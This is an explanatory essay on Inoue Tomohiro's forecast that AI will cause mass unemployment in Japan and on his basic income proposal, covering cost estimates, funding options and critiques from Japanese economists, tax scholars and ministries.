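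In the United States, computers had been reducing clerical work for years before ChatGPT. Inoue's examples from 2021 are call center staff, travel agents and bookkeepers. Meanwhile, manual jobs and highly paid intellectual jobs were both growing, a pattern economists call polarization. By 2026 there were signs of trouble in programming, one of the occupations where AI is strongest. Inoue points to an "AI hiring ice age" in the US, on his slide about coding agents, and to falling mid-career recruitment of middle-aged programmers in Japan.

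But overall US unemployment was still below 5% in 2026, which shows that displaced workers could still find other jobs. Office workers may still have been hurt, since a bookkeeper who becomes a delivery driver at half the pay counts as employed. So far, the evidence for Inoue's prediction that office jobs would go first is much stronger than the evidence for mass job loss.

### Three reasons for a basic income

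Inoue's answer to these job losses is a basic income. Since 2016 his example has been ¥70,000 a month per person, or ¥280,000 for a family of four. He describes the result as a "post-labor society" (脱労働社会), in which work still exists but people can build their lives around hobbies, housework, raising children or play.

Inoue's most direct reason for a basic income is that people who have only their labor to sell would lose their income, while the owners of factories without workers would gain from every improvement in technology.

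The second reason is that Japan's public assistance is means-tested, and Inoue argues that officials could not decide who deserves help once a large part of the population qualified. But a government could hire more officials or automate the checks. A better argument for a basic income is that screening would save less money if most people qualified. If 80% of people did, screening would exclude only the other 20%, and the government could pay them too and recover the money through taxes.

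The third reason is weak demand. If machines produced more while workers earned less, the extra output might go unsold, and Inoue has warned since 2016 of a deep deflationary slump. In 2026 he also cites a scenario by Citrini Research in which AI automates most intellectual work within a few years and creates "ghost GDP", with productivity rising but incomes falling.

This danger is hard to reconcile with his second claim. In the growth model, owners use whatever they don't consume to build more machines, so somebody always buys the output. If they expected a slump, they would stop building, and growth would not accelerate. A basic income would help in that case by giving people money to spend. But if owners kept investing, taxing them to pay for other people's consumption could lower the saving rate s and slow growth. A country might still want a basic income despite the slower growth, but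 it would need a reason other than weak demand.

### What it would cost

Japan has about 124 million people, so the gross cost is easy to work out:

¥70,000 × 12 × 124 million ≈ ¥104 trillion a year

Yamada (2021), in *Basic Income from the Perspective of Minimum Living Security*, used a slightly larger population figure and calculated a total of ¥106 trillion, about 90% of Japan's spending on all social security benefits, including medical and nursing care.

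The net cost is much lower because most people would pay some of the money back in tax. With a flat income tax of 30%, someone earning ¥2.8 million would pay ¥840,000 in tax and receive the same amount in basic income, so they would be no richer or poorer even though the two payments total ¥1.68 million.

The economist Harada Yutaka worked out a full plan of this kind in 2015, with ¥70,000 a month for adults and ¥30,000 for people under 20. Morinobu (2024), in *ベーシックインカムと給付付き税額控除* ("Basic Income and Refundable Tax Credits"), goes through the figures, which are based on data for 2012:

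| Item | ¥ trillion a year |
|---|---|
| Gross cost | 96.3 |
| Flat 30% tax on wages and self-employment income | 77.3 |
| Existing income tax that it replaces | −13.9 |
| Remaining gap | 32.9 |
| Basic pension, child allowance and employment insurance abolished | 19.9 |
| Cuts to public works, welfare and other budgets | 15.9 |

The cuts more than cover the gap. A single person earning ¥6 million would pay ¥1.8 million in tax and receive ¥840,000, a net payment of ¥960,000, compared with about ¥1.1 million in tax and social insurance under the existing system. It is less clear who would lose from the cuts and whether the new tax would raise as much as Harada expected.

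Suzuki Wataru, an economist at Gakushuin University, proposed a more generous plan that would pay ¥100,000 a month to everyone aged 15 or over and ¥66,000 to younger children. Its gross cost is ¥145 trillion. Abolishing many benefits and tax deductions would still leave a larger gap of ¥45.5 trillion, equal to almost 22 percentage points of extra consumption tax. The Tokyo Foundation compares a similar gross cost, ¥140 trillion for ¥100,000 a month, with total tax revenue of only about ¥60 trillion. That comparison overstates the burden, since most people would pay some of the money back.

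### What is left to tax

In his 2018 book *AI時代の新・ベーシックインカム論* ("A New Theory of Basic Income for the AI Era"), Inoue proposes funding a basic income through both taxes and money creation. His publisher, Kobunsha, describes the money-creation part on its book website 本がすき。 as a move from a bank-centered money system to one centered on the people. Today commercial banks create most new money by lending. Under a system like Inoue's, the government could give new money directly to citizens.

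This would work best in the slump he fears, when machines can produce more than people can afford to buy, and would be much riskier at other times. Yamada's objection to paying for a basic income with government bonds applies here too. If prices rose, the ¥70,000 would buy less, and the government could not issue more money to make up the difference without raising prices further. New money could therefore supplement taxes when demand was weak, but people could not rely on it to pay their rent.

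Taxes would have to provide most of the money. Harada's plan relies on a 30% tax on about ¥257 trillion of income from work, so it would fail if most workers lost their jobs, which is the situation for which Inoue wants a basic income. If income from work fell by 80%, roughly the job loss in Inoue's one-tenth estimate, the tax would raise about ¥15 trillion instead of ¥77 trillion.

The government would have to tax the owners of machines, on either their profits or their spending. The ¥104 trillion needed for the basic income is about 17% of Japan's current GDP of roughly ¥600 trillion. If a pure mechanized economy raised output to 5.6 times its present level, as in the earlier AK examples, the same payment would take only 3% of GDP, and people without capital would live on a tiny share of a very rich economy. Keeping the payment at 17% of GDP would give each person about ¥390,000 a month.

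On Inoue's schedule, office jobs would start to disappear around 2030, but explosive growth would come only later, with robots. Japan might therefore have to replace a lot of lost wages for a decade or more before its economy was much richer.

The profits may also arise in another country. In 2018 Inoue expected the United States or China to take off first, and asked whether Japan would be left on the stagnating path. If Japanese companies replaced their clerks with software from California, much of the money they once paid in wages would become profit in the United States, and Japan would find that profit hard to tax.

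## How economists, tax scholars and ministries in Japan have responded

Inoue's 2016 book came out just as AI became big news in Japan. The morning edition of the Nikkei newspaper carried 107 articles mentioning AI in 2014, 1,096 in 2016 and 2,199 in 2018. Yamamoto Isamu (2019), a labor economist at Keio University, gives these counts in *本書の問題意識と概要* ("The Book's Concerns and Outline"), his introduction to a volume of essays on AI by economists. He thought economists had fallen behind because there was little to study, since only 14.1% of companies had adopted AI by September 2017. Meanwhile, journalistic and sometimes inflammatory claims had spread.

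Inoue wrote that volume's chapter on basic income, which assumes that AGI will arrive. Most of the other chapters assume narrow AI and cover subjects such as education, finance and self-driving cars. Three respond to the general fear of mass unemployment, but not to Inoue's argument. Nihei (2023), in *How Has "the Future of Employment" been Described*, surveyed employment forecasts since the 1980s. Most of them predict that new technology will replace some existing jobs, and propose education, redistribution and income security in response. They differ mainly in how many jobs would be lost.

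### Leaving AGI aside

Two university papers cite Inoue's 2016 book, each in a single footnote. Nakashio (2017), in *人口減少下でのテクノロジー失業に関する諸問題* ("Problems of Technological Unemployment under Population Decline"), cites it for the debate over whether mass unemployment would require a basic income. He thought AGI was a long way off and studied narrow AI, partly because companies would not pay for a humanlike robot while plenty of people were willing to do the work for less. Even so, he concluded, like Inoue, that workers would have nowhere to go if AI and robots spread through every sector.

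The other paper is *AI時代を見据えたキャリア教育の考察* ("Career Education for the Age of AI"), by a different Inoue, the education scholar Inoue Kaneo (2018). He recommends the book as reading on AGI around 2030, but sides with two American writers who expected advanced AGI to take another 40 to 50 years. He wants schools to teach students to work alongside narrow AI until then.

Komatsu (2018) does not cite Inoue, but *人工知能が経済成長に及ぼす影響* ("The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth") deals with the same question as his growth model. Komatsu puts narrow AI into a Solow model. The number of workers falls by a fraction n each year, partly because AI replaces them, and the efficiency of the remaining workers rises by a fraction g. In the steady state, output grows each year by

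(1 + g)(1 − n) − 1 = g − n − gn

With g at 2% and n at 1%, that is just under 1%. Because production still needs people, growth doesn't accelerate. Inoue's model implies the same for narrow AI, so the two economists' disagreement is about whether AGI is coming. Four years before ChatGPT came out, Komatsu saw no prospect of AGI, partly because, he argued, computers had made almost no progress in understanding meaning for 50 years. He cited Siri and Google Translate as examples.

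### From half of all jobs to a tenth

The most famous number in the Japanese debate is Frey and Osborne's estimate that machines could replace about half of all jobs. In *AIと雇用（下）* ("AI and Employment, Part 2"), also from 2019, Yamamoto explained why other researchers had arrived at about 10%. Frey and Osborne assumed that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks. Researchers at the OECD used data on individual workers' tasks, which vary a lot within an occupation. Yamamoto added that the higher estimate depended on the subjective forecasts of machine-learning experts. It also considered only what was technically possible, not what the machines would cost employers.

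Inoue replies to this kind of objection in his 2026 slides, though he does not mention Yamamoto there. He divides a shop assistant's job into working the till, watching for items that have run out and checking deliveries. A self-checkout takes over only the till, so the occupation survives but the shop needs fewer assistants. He therefore thinks the right question is how far employment falls in each occupation and in the country as a whole, not whether occupations, or all human work, will disappear.

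This makes the 10% figure less reassuring, because it counts only the jobs at high risk. Suppose machines could do all the work in 10 of every 100 jobs and a quarter of the work in the other 90. Employers could then manage with about a third fewer workers, unless lower prices brought in more customers.

Yamamoto expects employers to give people more demanding work instead. Companies that used AI to read and score new graduates' job applications did not cut their personnel staff, who spent more time on difficult cases and on meeting applicants. In his survey of about 10,000 workers, those who already worked with AI said their jobs had become more rewarding, while the others expected AI to make theirs less rewarding. But a survey of workers misses anyone who has already lost a job. The personnel staff also had other work to move to, because the AI of 2019 could not handle the difficult cases.

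Yamamoto summarizes two other chapters of the 2019 volume that draw on the history of automation. Kitao Sagiri and Yamamoto report projections in which even a bold rollout of robots lowers the employment rate by at most 2 percentage points and wages by at most 3%. Wakatabe Masazumi shows that Americans in the 1960s also feared that technology would cause unemployment. A 1966 US government report found that it had not, but recommended a guaranteed minimum income as a last line of defense. The fears faded when growth picked up and unemployment fell.

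Inoue answers that the machines in all these cases were narrow and left workers other jobs to learn. This fairly answers the argument from history, but it makes his forecast depend entirely on AGI and gives no reason to expect mass unemployment from the systems companies had bought by 2019.

Japanese employment practices might also slow job losses. Yamamoto notes that regular employees often change posts within a company and so are used to learning new tasks. He considers non-regular workers, about 40% of employees, much more exposed because their work is about 25% more routine. Komatsu points out that Japanese courts do not accept higher productivity as grounds for dismissal, and he expects AI to shorten working hours instead. However, these rules protect only people who already have jobs. Companies can still stop hiring, and Inoue says on his slides that coding agents have this effect.

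### A threshold for job losses

Miyamoto Hiroaki, an economist at Hitotsubashi University, does not name Inoue either, but one of his findings supports Inoue's case. In *AIが進展すると人は仕事を失うのか* ("Will People Lose Their Jobs as AI Advances?"), Miyamoto (2026) describes three forces: automation cuts jobs, higher productivity raises demand and investment, and new tasks and industries create jobs. Past data give no clear evidence that technical progress raises unemployment in the long run.

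But the balance might change suddenly. In a study with Kudoh Noritaka of Nagoya University, Miyamoto found that there may be a threshold in the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines, a measure of how easily employers can switch from people to machines. Change looks gradual until the elasticity passes this threshold, after which job losses and wage cuts spread quickly. Recent US data show signs that the threshold has been falling.

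In 2015, Inoue assumed that AGI "substitutes perfectly for human labor", which means an infinite elasticity of substitution, above any threshold. If Miyamoto and Kudoh are right, two centuries of mostly harmless automation do not show that future automation will be harmless too, because all of it could have happened below the threshold. Their finding does not indicate when the threshold would be crossed.

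In another study, they found that AI does less harm where workers can move easily between industries and occupations. This makes Miyamoto worry about Japan, where people change jobs less and have more trouble finding new work after losing a job. He wants the government to make moving easier. That would help only until robots could do the jobs that displaced office workers might move into.

Miyamoto takes that later stage seriously. Following scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek, he writes that wages could rise while AI mainly assists people and then drop sharply once it replaces them. If so, a few years of rising wages would not show that Inoue was wrong. Miyamoto adds that societies might choose to keep people in some jobs, such as judging, policing and teaching.

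### A projection for 2040

The most detailed Japanese projection comes from the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a government-affiliated research body. Fukao, Matsuo and Yoshino (2025), in *AI・ロボット技術と生産構造の変化* ("AI and Robot Technology and Changes in the Structure of Production"), do not mention Inoue. Their projection works as follows:

1. In late 2024, 13 experts estimated how good AI and robots would be at 53 skills and abilities in 2024, 2030 and 2040. A skill counted only if a company with about 500 employees could install the system within a year and save more than it spent.
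2. Comparing these levels with the requirements of 504 occupations gives an automation risk for each occupation and then for each industry.
3. Companies take another eight years to adopt what has become profitable.
4. The cost of using machines falls by 4.87% a year relative to the cost of using people. Workplaces with 1,000 or more employees adopt four years earlier than those with 500 to 999, and workplaces with 200 to 299 employees adopt six years later.

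The result is the share of each industry's spending on work that would go to AI and robots in 2040, which varies widely. The main occupations in elderly care and medicine are about equally exposed, but elderly care would automate much more slowly because care homes are small. Only 15% of care workers are in workplaces with 100 or more employees, compared with 51% in medicine. The three economists do not give a total for jobs lost.

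Their model also assumes that production always requires labor. Wages make up 62% of a task's cost when people do it and 38% when AI and robots do it. The 38% is a provisional figure based on today's information services industry. If machines took over half of the work, measured by cost, labor's share of that cost would fall from 62% to 50%, and it could never fall below 38%. In Inoue's model labor's share approaches zero, so the projection can't be used to test his claim about production without labor.

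It is more useful as a check on his timetable. If AI could profitably replace office workers in 2030, the eight-year lag would bring it to workplaces with 500 to 999 employees in 2038, and to those with 200 to 299 in 2044. The lag is a guess, and AI agents could shorten it by helping companies install them. But a collapse of employment in 2030 would require almost no lag.

### Tax credits or free services

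In his 2019 chapter, Inoue expects only a few "superstar" workers to earn enough to live on once AGI is widespread. He would tax these workers, companies and shareholders to fund a basic income. He accepts that a basic income could make people work less, but says the effect depends on the amount.

Morinobu Shigeki, a tax scholar at the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, shares the worry that AI will enrich the people who can use it while others lose their jobs, but he considers a basic income impractical because of its cost and its possible effect on work. He criticizes the plans of Harada and Suzuki, whom he singles out for putting figures on the funding, but some of his criticism also applies to Inoue's plan. Harada and Inoue both propose ¥70,000 a month for adults, far below the roughly ¥130,000 that a single person in their fifties can receive in public assistance, including rent.

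Morinobu also calls it unscientific to give up on taxes and pay for a basic income with newly created money. He argues that governments react to inflation too slowly, an objection that applies to the part of Inoue's plan that relies on money creation. Japan began debating a land tax in 1989, when prices were soaring, but introduced it only in 1992, when they were already falling.

Morinobu prefers a refundable tax credit, which tops up low earnings and pays cash to people who owe too little tax to use all of it. In his American example, a couple with two children receives a credit that rises with its earnings, reaching $5,036 at $12,590, so low earners gain by working. The credit stays at that level until the couple earns $21,450, then shrinks to zero at $45,373. Morinobu and Inoue both draw on Milton Friedman's negative income tax, which Morinobu treats as the origin of the credit and Inoue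 as a close relative of basic income. The credit, however, goes only to people who work.

The evidence that a basic income would discourage work is weak. Morinobu describes a trial in Finland that paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years. They worked six days a year more than the comparison group. But the trial was short, the payment was small, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund it.

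Morinobu's tax credit suits a country where people have low-paid jobs, but if most people lost their paid work, it would miss those who needed it most. At the American rate of 40 cents per dollar earned, a worker whose wages robots had pushed down to ¥560,000 a year would receive ¥224,000, and someone with no earnings would receive nothing. Inoue's basic income would pay each of them ¥840,000.

Ide Eisaku, an economist at Keio University, would make services free instead of paying a basic income. In 2020 the government spent ¥13 trillion on paying everyone ¥100,000. Ide (2021), in *"Basic Income" and "Basic Services"*, calculates that the same ¥13 trillion could make universities, nursing care and disability services free and cut patients' share of medical bills from 30% to 20%. It would also give 12 million households ¥20,000 a month for housing, and unemployed people ¥50,000 a month. Raising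 the consumption tax by 6 percentage points would pay for this, whereas he estimates that a basic income of ¥70,000 a month would need a tax rate of 45%. Services cost less because people use them only when they need them.

Ide does not name Inoue, but he calls the argument that AI will take people's jobs outdated, because he expects people to move on to more advanced tasks that machines cannot do. He also cites Yamada Seiji, a former president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, who found the idea "laughable". Inoue had presented his thesis at that society's conference five years earlier. Ide wrote before ChatGPT's release, when he had little reason to plan for AI that could also do those advanced tasks.

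His budget depends on this assumption. It allows ¥2.1 trillion a year for 3.5 million unemployed people. If 80% of jobs disappeared, as Inoue's one-tenth estimate implies, about 51 million people would qualify, at a cost of about ¥31 trillion a year. Each person would still have only ¥50,000 a month for food and everything else, with another ¥20,000 for some households. Free services are a cheaper way to help people when most of them earn wages. In Inoue's economy, people would still need a basic income, though free services could make it go further.

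### An audience in the ministries

The government was already worried about automation when Inoue's book appeared. In April 2016, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry projected that Japan would have 7.35 million fewer jobs by 2030 if it did not adapt to AI and robots, and 1.61 million fewer if it took the lead in them. Nakashio treats these losses as future unemployment, but he also cites a forecast that the population aged 15 to 64 would shrink by about 6 million between 2015 and 2025. There might therefore have been nobody to fill most of the lost jobs.

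Like Inoue, the ministry feared that Japan would fall behind countries that automated faster. It concluded that companies should adopt AI quickly and that workers should retrain and be able to change jobs more easily. It saw AI mainly as a way to relieve a shortage of workers.

Other parts of the government have since taken an interest in Inoue himself. He gave his September 2018 lecture to a study group on the year 2050 at the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism. In 2024 the Cabinet Office listed his book *AI失業* in the references to a report chapter, among many studies of AI and employment. His 2026 slides for the communications ministry are numbered 2-3, which suggests they were one of several papers for the same meeting.

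Officials evidently thought Inoue's views worth hearing, but inviting or citing him does not commit a ministry to anything. Morinobu wrote in 2024 that no country had a basic income in place, and that in Japan the idea had only appeared in some parties' manifestos and scholars' proposals.

A RIETI column from June 2026, Ikeuchi Kenta's *Economics in the Age of AI*, comes closer to Inoue's subject, though it does not mention him. Ikeuchi, who helped create the automation index behind RIETI's 2040 projection, imagines a society in which AI and robots produce all necessary goods and services. He argues that good locations, energy, rare metals, status and political influence would still be scarce, so prices would still be useful. People without wages would need a basic income to take part in the market at all, perhaps combined with energy quotas and rights to healthcare and education.

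Ikeuchi adds that even if Inoue's monthly payment gave everyone enough money, the people who controlled the AI systems and robots would still have power over those who merely used them. He presents all this as a thought experiment and says that full automation is not a prediction for the near future. In Inoue's slides for the communications ministry, only a small minority of people are still working by 2050.
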